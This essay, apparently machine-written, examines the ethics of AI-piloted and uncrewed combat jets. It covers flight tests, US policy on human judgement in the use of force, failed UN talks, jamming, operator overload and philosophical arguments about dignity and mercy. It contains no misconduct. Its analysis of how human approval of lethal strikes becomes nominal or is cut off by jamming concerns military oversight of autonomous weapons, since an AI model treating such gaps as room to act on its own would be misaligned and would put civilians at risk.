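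Air forces also have practical reasons to leave the pilot out. Tory Bruno, then chief executive of the rocket company United Launch Alliance, gives an unusually ambitious one in *The AI aircraft debate rages, but both sides are wrong* (2025). He says an F-18 pilot can handle a turn of 7.5g, which makes her body feel seven and a half times its normal weight, and asks what an aircraft could do if engineers designed it for 20g.

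He also suggests that a small rocket could launch the aircraft from a canister and a net could catch it when it returned, so an air force could set up a base almost anywhere in about a day. He thinks a carrier that now holds 90 aircraft might hold 900 or more.

These are proposals, and Bruno names no aircraft that can do all this. The 20g turn might also help less than it sounds, because many air-to-air missiles can already turn harder. Arun Dawson, a researcher at King's College London, reports in TechCentral that, by some estimates, carrying a pilot reduces manoeuvring performance by as much as 80%, but he warns that others may dispute the figure. An ejection seat, an oxygen supply and a canopy do add weight and take up room.

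The argument from training is stronger. According to Aerospace America, training a fighter pilot takes millions of dollars and years of experience. Every new pilot has to start from the beginning. As Bruno says, an air force trains an AI pilot once. It can then copy the software into as many jets as it can build, although the software will still need retraining and retesting when the enemy changes tactics.

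Savings on the aircraft themselves are less certain. Dawson cites a 2011 study that found a surveillance drone cost roughly half as much over its life as a comparable crewed aircraft, but that figure is old, and a surveillance drone is very different from an armed jet. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft has not always reduced the number of people needed. In *The New Way of War*, Gross (2016) repeats an estimate that a Predator or Reaper takes about 30 people to operate and another 80 to analyse what it collects. An AI pilot could replace some of the first group, but somebody would still have to study the targets.

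The practical case bears on Strawser's second and third premises. If a pilot makes the aircraft slower to build and easier to shoot down, keeping her aboard may endanger both her and the troops who depend on the aircraft. The practical case would not settle the moral question even if every figure were right, because an act that saves money can still be wrong.

The most direct moral argument for uncrewed aircraft is that no crew is aboard to be killed or captured when one is shot down. According to Aerospace America, a former US Air Force chief of staff warned that a war with China could bring losses on the scale of the Second World War. Losing 200 uncrewed jets in such a war would be very expensive, but losing 200 crewed fighters would also leave many of their crews dead or captured, and others might die trying to rescue them.

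Bruno would still keep human pilots for supporting troops on the ground, where he thinks their judgement is most valuable, and would use AI aircraft to win control of the air and strike deep inside enemy territory. This division is morally odd. Deep strikes hit bridges, power stations and headquarters, many of them in cities, and deciding whether to bomb a headquarters next to a block of flats takes as much judgement as anything a pilot does for the infantry.

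### What the tests of AI pilots have measured

The first famous test was AlphaDogfight, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in August 2020. Software from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights using only guns. Aerospace America attributes the result partly to superhuman aim from angles that seemed impossible. The software also received the other aircraft's exact position, which no real radar or camera provides.

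Three later tests took AI pilots out of the simulator.

| Test | Who was aboard | What the software did | How it got its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, a modified F-16 (2023) | Safety pilots who could take over | Flew close-range mock combat against a crewed F-16 | The testers supplied an opponent |
| Centaur on a Gripen E (2025) | A pilot who could take over | Manoeuvred for long-range shots and told the pilot when to fire | The testers supplied an opponent |
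| YFQ-44A missile launch (2026) | Nobody | Flew the jet and carried out the firing sequence | A person authorised a shot at a simulated aircraft |

The X-62A flights showed that software could fly a real jet close to another crewed aircraft. DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights are not evidence that the software fights better than a human pilot.

Centaur, an AI pilot made by the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter on three flights in May and June 2025. It worked beyond visual range, where a pilot must manage distance and sensors over several minutes before firing. This is closer than a gun duel to how modern fighter pilots expect to fight. The missile launch in July 2026 showed that an AI pilot could do part of this work with nobody aboard to take over.

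The US Air Force is also training AI pilots in F-16s under Project Venom, and Dawson says the service plans to transfer the software to drones. Since 2020, AI pilots have proved useful outside simulators.

But none of these tests required the software to decide whether it was right to kill anybody. It never had to work out whether a distant radar contact was a bomber or an airliner, or whether a damaged fighter heading for home was still worth shooting down. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military AI system don't always apply to another. The same caution should apply to successes, because software that wins every dogfight may still be bad at recognising a civilian.

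An air force could test Arkin's prediction more directly by giving aircrew, remote crews and software the same simulated strikes, including some with civilians nearby and some with misleading information. It would need to count how often each attacked someone who should have been spared and how often each failed to attack a military target, because software that never fired would never harm a civilian.

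Mistakes of distinction would be fairly easy to score, since the testers would know who was in the car. Proportionality would be harder to score, because experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about whether destroying a particular radar is worth a family's lives. The testers would first have to decide whose judgement the software should match.

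## The case for a human decision made from anywhere

If experienced commanders can disagree about whether destroying a radar is worth killing a family, it is reasonable to want a person to make that choice, whether from a cockpit or from a trailer in Nevada. On this middle view, a combat aircraft should kill only when a human has judged the attack and authorised it.

Requiring a human decision, but letting the person make it from anywhere, preserves much of what people value in a pilot, including her empathy and her ability to refuse an unlawful order, without putting her in danger for its own sake. It also fits what the U.S. Air Force has promised about its new uncrewed jets, that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will keep command and control of the aircraft at all times. An enemy who can jam the link between the operator and the aircraft could make the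 second promise very hard to keep.

### Judgement at 8,000 miles

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who has flown Predators and holds an Oxford doctorate in philosophy, defends remote crews in his book *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* He uses the term *judgment gap*, which NDU Press explains as the distance between the point where a person applies judgement and its effects. He accepts that a wide gap imposes limits, but he thinks that a crew in no danger may find it easier to weigh the demands of the moment against ethics and strategy, and that modern crews know the battlefield intimately.

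A crew may be 8,000 miles from the target, but they watch it on a screen 18 inches from their eyes, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral* points out. Chapa rejects the ideas that crews treat killing as a video game and that it usually leaves them traumatised. With some exceptions, he writes, they are "emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD".

Publishers Weekly called *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* "somewhat self-serving", and the former Predator pilot who wrote it does have reasons to think well of Predator crews. He has also seen what they see, which most of their critics haven't. A more serious doubt is how far his experience applies to the new jets, because a fighter pilot directing several fast jets won't have the hours that a Predator crew can spend watching a target.

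The judgement gap also includes the time between the human decision and the strike. In the radar strike, the commander who activated an autonomous jet might be only fifty miles away, but he decided hours before the car appeared. Whoever is in the car would be better off if the decision were made by a remote crew thousands of miles away who could see it.

### American rules on who decides

The Air Force's rule for CCA is stricter than the Pentagon's general policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so the policy does not require a person to approve each shot.

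Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sorts weapons into kinds and specifies which of them need special approval.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft doesn't. If a pilot tells an FQ-44A to shoot down the four fighters on her radar, the jet is semi-autonomous even if its software determines when to fire. If she tells it to shoot down any fighter of that model it meets, the jet is autonomous.

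The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must normally approve each one before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. The officials have to check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off or ask an operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

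Some defensive weapons don't need the review. One exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, if an operator supervises them and can step in. It would presumably cover an FQ-44A shooting down an incoming missile. It is less clear whether the exemption should cover attacks on a crewed fighter, which is equipment with a person inside.

The Air Force could therefore drop its own rule for CCA without breaking the directive, as long as the right officials agreed.

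### What changed in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to its policy.

The memorandum gives some hints about the direction of policy. Trump wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, but he also wants systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop, who can only watch and intervene, would meet that definition, but the middle view requires a person to make the decision.

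The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg, which obtained the document, reports that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which humans start the action to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and progress by America's adversaries may also require "completely autonomous systems".

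The same document warns about relying too heavily on AI and about "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter doesn't contradict this, since it is about the future and doesn't authorise any weapon today. But it shows that military planners regard human approval as something they might have to give up.

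The Pentagon has also resisted suppliers' attempts to write the rule into a contract. Anthropic, an AI company whose software the Pentagon uses on classified networks, wanted assurances that the military would not put its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP. Anthropic's stated reason was that the technology is not reliable enough yet. That reason could lapse as software improves, so someone who thinks a human must always decide needs a different one.

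### No treaty from Geneva

No international treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack, and an attempt to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons failed in November 2026. It took place in Geneva, at a conference of members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations. After a week of argument, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The accord may or may not be binding.

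The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia did so most openly. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone from the text by 3:30 on the last morning. Løvold also blames the United States. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome.

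About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing the Guardian. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately stalled while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept.

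The more important defeat for the middle view may have come in September. RBC-Ukraine reported that month that American and Russian delegates had removed from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement was close to what supporters of the middle view want.

Even a strong treaty might have allowed some attacks that nobody approves individually. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. An uncrewed jet that attacked only radars might be legal under such a treaty if it obeyed the restrictions.

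### When the link is jammed

If an enemy jams the link between a jet and its remote operator, the operator can't approve anything, and only someone aboard or the jet's own software can decide whether to fire. The Air Force's rule forbids the software to decide, so a jet with nobody aboard has to hold its fire.

Holding fire may be acceptable when the jet is attacking. The radar beside the road survives, although it may shoot somebody down in the meantime. Holding fire is much harder to accept when the jet is protecting someone. Suppose an FQ-44A is escorting an F-22 and detects an enemy fighter about to fire at the F-22, but the link is jammed. If the FQ-44A waits for permission, the F-22's pilot may die because of a rule meant to preserve human judgement. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons does not help much, because it depends on a supervisor who can step in, and the jamming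 has cut the supervisor off.

A pilot who flies close to the uncrewed jet reduces the danger, since a short link is generally harder to jam than a satellite link. If she has already told the jet to attack a particular formation when the link fails, its software can finish the attack without further instructions, much as a homing missile does now. But the information behind her decision becomes more outdated every minute, and she can't call off the attack if she discovers that the formation is escorting an airliner.

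In the remaining cases, a pilot aboard is the only human who can still decide. This is a strong reason to keep a seat in the F-47, and it doesn't depend on courage or shared risk. The pilot may also have lost contact with headquarters and so know less than usual, but she can look at the target and turn away.

Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, recommends keeping crewed aircraft until the end of the century. He is a US Navy pilot who trained on the EA-18G Growler, an electronic warfare jet. He describes a division of labour in which a person chooses the targets and weapons while software handles the manoeuvring. This division makes sense as long as the person and the software can communicate.

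### One minute, shared among several jets

Suppose two jets are flying straight at each other at 600 knots, so the distance between them shrinks at 1,200 knots. If they start 20 nautical miles apart, they will meet in one minute. A pilot in one of them has at most that minute to identify the other aircraft and decide whether to shoot it down.

If she were instead directing several uncrewed jets from an F-22, each could have its own enemy 20 miles away and need her permission to fire. It isn't clear how many jets the Air Force expects one person to manage, but *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) mentions earlier proposals ranging from three to eight.

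| Uncrewed jets asking at once | Seconds per request if she has the whole minute | Seconds per request if she has half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The last column is probably more realistic, because she has her own aircraft to fly and the missiles have to be launched well before the jets meet.

This is still close to a worst case. Eight jets will seldom need a decision at the same moment, and a pilot who detects an enemy at 80 nautical miles has four minutes at the same speed. She can also make one decision about a whole formation. But a pilot alone in a fighter with one enemy in front of her never has to split her minute among several jets, and an enemy who knew how the Americans worked would try to make all eight jets need decisions at once.

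Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the office that buys the Air Force's aircraft, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was "literally overwhelming" the service's operators. With CCA in mind, he added that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". This was an opinion rather than an experimental result, but he has little reason to exaggerate problems in his own service's programme.

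Cropsey wants the pilot's decision to be simple, like using a phone whose screen hides complicated electronics. That would save time, but somebody has to choose what the screen leaves out. The pilot can understand a symbol for an enemy radar with a box marked "approve" in a second, but the symbol doesn't show her the car. As her choice gets simpler, more of the judgment happens before she sees anything.

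Adding people would help more, because eight operators on the ground could each take one jet and have a full minute for it. But they would depend on long links that an enemy can jam. The F-22 pilot nearby has the best link but the least time. An air force could pass requests between the operators and the pilot, but a capable enemy would jam the ground stations first and then keep the pilot busy.

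### Supervising a jet that does something unexpected

A test pilot who has flown with CCA describes another difficulty in War on the Rocks. When the software first controlled one of these jets in the air, it only had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on a map, but the jet made an inappropriate turn. The test pilot stepped in and sent it to a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of a collision. An expert on the software was always on call, which won't be true in combat.

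The test pilot compares the operator's job to handling a dog. Crews of older aircraft could treat strange behaviour as a fault. The new software looks for solutions nobody programmed, so a strange turn may be a mistake or a good idea the operator hasn't had. Operators learn little from existing manuals and policies beyond how to approve or veto what the machine does. The test pilot wants a manual on how to judge surprises, and wants the operator's spare attention included in the risk calculation.

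This is sensible advice about flying, and even in the most ambitious future the test pilot describes, software doesn't select the targets or fire the weapons. But flying the jet and deciding whether to fire affect each other. If a jet takes an unexpected route and then requests permission to fire, the operator may not know why it is there or what it has detected. The jet is not much use if she refuses whenever she is puzzled, but if she has learned to trust it when it does something unexpected, she may approve the shot for that reason alone.

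### When approval is only nominal

The person in the loop is merely pressing a button unless she can stop a bad attack. The time she needs varies, since four seconds may be enough to decide about a missile coming straight at her but too short to decide about a car on the road. She must also be able to see the facts that would count against the attack, and her commanders must be prepared for her to say no.

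Suppose software sends an operator 100 requests to fire, and 98 of them are right. If she approves them all, she will also be right 98 times, but the two mistakes will kill the same people they would have killed without her. If she studies each request and stops both mistakes, but loses ten good shots because she was slow, whether her review is worthwhile depends on whom the mistakes would have killed and what the ten shots would have achieved.

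An air force could test whether its operators catch the machine's mistakes by hiding known mistakes in its exercises and counting how many they catch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, is a reason to expect them to miss some. If they caught almost none, "human in the loop" would be an empty phrase, and it would be hard to blame the operator for what the jet did.

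The operator's choice may also be narrower than it looks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If software reduces 300 radar contacts to three and an operator chooses one of them, she has selected the target, so her jet may well count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. But she has no chance to notice if the software misread one of the other 297 or left out the best choice.

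### Deciding in advance

The best reply to both jamming and the shortage of time is to make more of the decision earlier, when people have hours to think. After checking that no airliners were due to cross the area, a commander might allow a jet to attack only over a stretch of sea 100 miles from land, for half an hour, and only against two types of enemy fighter. The Pentagon's directive already requires limits on time and area. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, seems to be thinking along these lines. According to AP, he can imagine AI determining what to hit, but says humans need confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

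People already accept something similar with artillery. An officer who orders his guns to shell a wood full of enemy soldiers doesn't see or approve each death, but nobody doubts that he decided to kill them. The Red Cross thinks autonomous weapons are different because they can be unpredictable, whereas a bullet has a distinct and predictable path. This is a good objection to some weapons, but it is weaker if the commander can predict fairly well what the jet will attack inside the area he has chosen, which testers can check.

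This reply creates a problem, though, because a jet that may attack any fighter of two types is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A strict supporter of the middle view would say that nobody has judged the particular attack, and would rather give up the shot. A less strict supporter would count limits set in advance as a human decision, but then the view differs from letting the machine decide only in how tight the limits are.

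The strict version seems too strict over the empty sea. Little that happens there in half an hour would change the commander's mind, though a damaged fighter flying home might. On the road beside the radar, the facts change whenever a vehicle comes round the bend. A rule to hold fire within fifty metres of any vehicle treats a family car the same as the radar crew's truck, and a more selective rule would need software that can reliably tell them apart. Until someone has shown that software can do this, a jet that loses its link over that road should not drop its bomb, even though the radar may go on to shoot down another aircraft.

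## Whether being killed by an AI pilot is a distinct wrong

Some people would object to letting a jet choose its targets even if its software could tell a family car from a military truck as reliably as any human crew. Their objection is easiest to examine if everything else stays the same.

Two hypothetical strikes hit identical radars, each with a crew of four and no civilians for miles. In the first, a remote operator studies the video, concludes that the radar is a lawful target and releases a bomb. In the second, software analyses equally clear video, classifies the radar as a lawful target and releases the same kind of bomb. All eight soldiers die instantly. If the second crew suffered a wrong that the first did not, better software can't remove it. Otherwise, the case against autonomous attack has to depend on other things, such as mistakes, who is responsible for them, and how easily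 governments go to war.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners put this objection first. Better technology could answer an argument about harm to civilians, and that argument also implies that autonomous attacks on soldiers are acceptable as long as civilians are safe. The article instead proposes the principle that only humans should ever make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. This principle still needs a justification, and philosophers have tried to provide one in several ways.

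### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a ban partly for the sake of dignity. Policing is a poor guide to war, but Heyns also wrote that when anyone uses force, the right to dignity mainly protects the people targeted, as Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, reports. An argument that draws on both men's concerns would run:

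1. Every human being has an inherent worth, and soldiers do not lose theirs by putting on a uniform.
2. Whoever decides to take a life must appreciate the worth of that life.
3. Software can't appreciate it.
4. So if software decides which people a weapon kills, it violates their dignity, even if the attack is lawful.

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the German philosopher Birnbacher (2016) calls dignity an "essentially open concept". This openness is useful in a treaty, since even fierce opponents can sign the same sentence, but it makes the concept hard to use in an argument. According to Zając, Birnbacher objects to people who stretch the word to cover everything immoral or use it to end a conversation. Anyone who thinks the software violated the radar crew's dignity should be able to say what it did to them that the operator did not do to his victims.

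Birnbacher also thinks that only civilians could have such a complaint, because soldiers are "part of the game". Zając accepts much of Birnbacher's account but rejects this part. A soldier may not kill an enemy by treachery, cause him needless suffering or shoot him after he has surrendered. We can therefore wrong someone we are entitled to kill by killing him in the wrong way. We would still need to show that letting software choose him is one of those ways.

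The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can show that being killed by an AI pilot is a distinct wrong. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus 2022) distinguishes a programmer's "macro-choice" to send a weapon against enemy soldiers from the weapon's "micro-choice" of one soldier over the two beside him. When a mortar crew shells an enemy position, nobody makes the micro-choice, and the shell kills whoever is near where it lands. If the shell doesn't violate a soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why a weapon that singles him out would.

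A critic might answer that the mortar crew at least know what death is. Leveringhaus replies that NATO's pilots over Kosovo bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet, and he finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Some of them may have thought about little else, but we don't usually ask what a pilot was thinking before we decide whether his bombing violated anyone's dignity.

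According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the general difficulty is finding a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. The attacker's ignorance of who will die doesn't qualify, because artillery crews rarely know. The weapon's inability to value life doesn't qualify either, because bullets can't value life. The most promising candidate is that something other than a person selected the victim, but this needs an explanation of why selection matters so much.

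### Respect between persons

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow takes his explanation from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel wrote in 1972 that whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject" and express an attitude to him rather than just to the situation. Applied to killing, this requirement explains some of the rules of war. A soldier who shoots an enemy gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If he shot the gunner's daughter to make the gunner surrender, he would be using her to put pressure on the gunner.

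Sparrow's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who kills in war must respect the humanity of the people he kills.
2. He can do that only by relating to them as one person to another and recognising what makes them liable to attack.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die.
4. The relationship is therefore missing, and the killing is disrespectful however reliably the weapon picks lawful targets.

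Sparrow himself raises the best objection, which is that the argument treats the robot as the killer when we could equally regard it as a tool with which an officer kills. The philosopher Michael Robillard likewise claims that designers and commanders make the real decisions. On that view, a human decided to kill both radar crews. It doesn't matter that the commander had nobody in particular in mind. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is there, and when a soldier lays a mine, it is not yet settled who will step on it.

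Sparrow points out that people who praise these weapons for making complex decisions can't so easily call them mere tools. If a commander orders a jet to destroy one radar at a known place, he has decided that the radar's crew may die. If he orders it to attack whatever would most weaken the enemy's air defences, and it picks a telephone exchange, he has decided much less about who may die. Robillard's claim is therefore convincing when the orders are narrow, but less so when they are broad.

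Sparrow thinks that even if the commander is the killer, the commander's choice of weapon may be disrespectful, because respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. According to Sparrow, most people feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them "like vermin".

This is Sparrow's answer to a popular defence of autonomous weapons, that a Hellfire missile does the same thing to its victim whether it comes from a crewed Apache helicopter, a Predator or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow says the commander launches the whole aircraft, so the aircraft is part of his means of killing. He is right that acts with the same physical result can express different things, as burying a dead enemy soldier and bulldozing him into a pit do, though both put him underground.

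Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines at first but soon got used to them. They say that only a romantic now thinks artillery is less respectful than killing face to face, and that robots may become just as familiar. The prediction is plausible, but people can also get used to things they were right to find repulsive. Simpson and Müller say they can't see how to object to the change without assuming what the objection is meant to prove.

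Their point considerably weakens the argument from convention. If being killed by software is insulting only because people currently regard it as an insult, the wrong is real but may not last. It must also be weighed against other ways of showing respect. *Robots and respect*, a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name in the same journal, suggests that if soldiers could permissibly carry out an attack, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is compatible with respect. Villagers might reasonably think that an attacker shows them very little respect by putting them in more danger to avoid insulting enemy soldiers.

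### Acting for the right reasons

Bradley Strawser, whose principle of unnecessary risk supports taking pilots out of aircraft, has also argued against letting software choose. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections. One is that nobody can turn good moral judgement into a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. That doesn't matter for the two radars, where the software got the answer right. Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always got it right:

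1. Killing in war is fully right only if whoever chooses to kill does so for the right reasons, such as protecting people from an unjust attack.
2. To act for a reason, one must have beliefs about what counts in favour of the act, or at least have the reason in mind.
3. Software has no beliefs and nothing in mind.
4. So there is a moral reason not to let software choose whom to kill, even when it chooses correctly.

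They support the argument with two examples of human soldiers. A sociopathic soldier might obey every order and every law without caring about the moral reasons for them. A racist soldier might enjoy killing people of the enemy's race, but kill only people the law allows him to kill. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either soldier to war, even if he did exactly what his comrades did.

But armies have always contained sociopaths, along with many soldiers who fire because they are frightened, because a friend has just died, because a sergeant shouted, or for no reason they could give. If a killing needs a good motive, many lawful killings have been wrong. Purves and colleagues reply that accepting a few sociopaths whom recruiters failed to notice is different from deliberately sending large numbers of them to war. An air force that bought a thousand autonomous jets would be doing something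 more like the second.

That is a good answer, but the comparison with human soldiers has limits. We distrust a sociopath partly because of what he might do when nobody is watching, and it is hard to set that worry aside even when the example requires it. The racist's hatred insults his victims, but software doesn't hate anyone. The commander who activated the jet may also have had excellent reasons, and we don't expect a homing missile to have reasons of its own.

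Purves and colleagues accept that their argument has an odd consequence. It gives us an objection to a landmine that can recognise and spare civilians that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They treat a machine's lack of right reasons as a serious consideration that others can outweigh, including a large enough reduction in mistakes, so they don't conclude that armies should stick to ordinary mines. But I doubt that an objection is very strong if it arises from making a mine safer for civilians.

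It is also unclear whether the radar crew could make this complaint themselves. A soldier might resent being shot by a man who hated him, but Purves and colleagues object to the autonomous strike because whatever chose the target lacked proper motives. This could give an air force a reason not to carry out such strikes even if it does not further wrong the people killed.

### The lost chance of mercy

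Leveringhaus has his own argument, which he first made in 2016 and calls the Argument from Human Agency. It doesn't depend on rights or dignity:

1. It is sometimes better to spare an enemy whom one is entitled to kill.
2. A soldier can do this out of pity or mercy, and soldiers have often held their fire even under orders.
3. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it attacks, and nobody is there to change the decision.
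4. Replacing people with such weapons therefore loses something valuable, and those who want to do it must show that the benefits are large enough.

Both radar crews died, but the one bombed by a human operator had a chance that he would relent. Suppose operators hold back in one lawful strike out of 200. Over 1,000 strikes, five radar crews would live who would have died if software had made the choice. That difference is real, but it is a difference in results, which the comparison of the two radars was supposed to exclude. If operators never relented, using software would remove only a possibility that no operator ever acted on, and it is harder to say why that should matter to the people on the ground.

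People other than the five crews may also be affected. A radar operator who survives because a remote crew took pity on him may guide the missile that kills somebody else tomorrow. Autonomous weapons would remove people's freedom to be cruel along with their freedom to be merciful. Leveringhaus accepts that because the enemy has no right to mercy, saving enough lives might justify giving it up, but he wants those who propose the exchange to prove that it would save those lives.

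Leveringhaus also considers the objection that older weapons have already made mercy difficult. A bomber pilot who can't see anyone has little to make him feel pity. But Leveringhaus says the pilot still has to press the button, whereas with an autonomous weapon there is nobody to press it or refuse. He thinks the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one largely disappears if the supervisor has almost no time to override it. He concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than we usually suppose. This is consistent, but it gives a government that already uses those weapons little reason to treat autonomous ones as a special case.

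Engineers could write some mercy into an AI pilot's rules, such as letting damaged aircraft go home. Such a rule might save more pilots than occasional acts of pity would, and the commander who approved it would deserve the credit. But people often show mercy because of something nobody thought to put in the rules, such as a soldier at the radar carrying a wounded friend.

In a passage that Zając quotes, Heyns similarly warns that replacing people with machines that meet minimum standards but can't rise above them may mean "giving up on hope for a better world". Zając replies that this would be a reason to use machines until people behaved better than the machines did. He concludes that the absence of mercy provides the only dignity-based argument that is valid and can't be reduced to another kind of objection, but that this argument is too weak to justify a global ban. I agree about the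 ban, although the argument could still be decisive where software's advantages are small.

### When software kills the wrong person

The eight people at the radars were all soldiers, but real weapons will also kill civilians by mistake. A civilian has a much stronger complaint than a soldier does, because nobody was entitled to kill him. That doesn't mean his complaint is stronger if software killed him than if a human crew did.

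Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a *tolerance level* from engineering. A bridge's tolerance level is how reliable it ought to be, given the harm its failure would do and the cost of making it more reliable. If a well-built bridge collapses in rain that comes once in 300 years, the deaths are tragic, but the engineer did nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon can also have a morally acceptable failure rate above zero, even though the civilians it endangers never agreed to the risk.

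To show when this would be fair, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In the example, each of 20 million people faces a small risk of death, and a government can choose among several ways to reduce the total risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
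| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times as likely to die. Reducing everyone's risk by different amounts is much easier to defend, because nobody is made worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could do this by eliminating the risk to the attacker's soldiers and only reducing the risk to the enemy's civilians. They require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

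Sparrow doubts that doing better than people is good enough. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. This is true, but it concerns wrongdoing rather than honest mistakes. Every commander who sends a thousand careful soldiers into battle knows that some will make fatal mistakes, and we don't think this forbids him from sending them. If software met both of Simpson and Müller's conditions, a civilian killed by a malfunction would have suffered a terrible loss, but not obviously a different kind of wrong from a civilian killed by a careful pilot's mistake.

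### From autopilot to target selection

All of these arguments concern the choice of a victim, so they give little reason to object to software that only flies. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks AI can take off, land, navigate and manoeuvre without raising serious ethical concerns. He worries about AI selecting and attacking targets, and cites a Raytheon vice president who said in 2022 that pilots might one day send armed drones close to an enemy position and "have them just fire at will".

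| System | What the software does | Who selects the target | A person's last chance to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Holds a course and altitude | The pilot | When she releases the weapon |
| Homing missile | Steers towards the target | The pilot, before launch | Usually when she launches it |
| AI that flies while a human fires | Manoeuvres the jet into position | The person who approves the shot | When she approves it |
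| AI that selects the target | Finds targets and attacks them | Software, within a commander's limits | At activation, unless a working link lets someone stop it |

A homing missile shows that the choice of target matters, not the machine's independence after launch. The missile may fly for a minute without instructions, and nobody may be able to call it back, but a pilot decided to shoot at a particular aircraft. An autonomous jet, by contrast, could fly very simply and still choose which of three radars to destroy. Software that matches radar signals against a library is therefore more of a moral novelty than an AI pilot that wins dogfights, even though it is much less impressive, if the library determines who dies.

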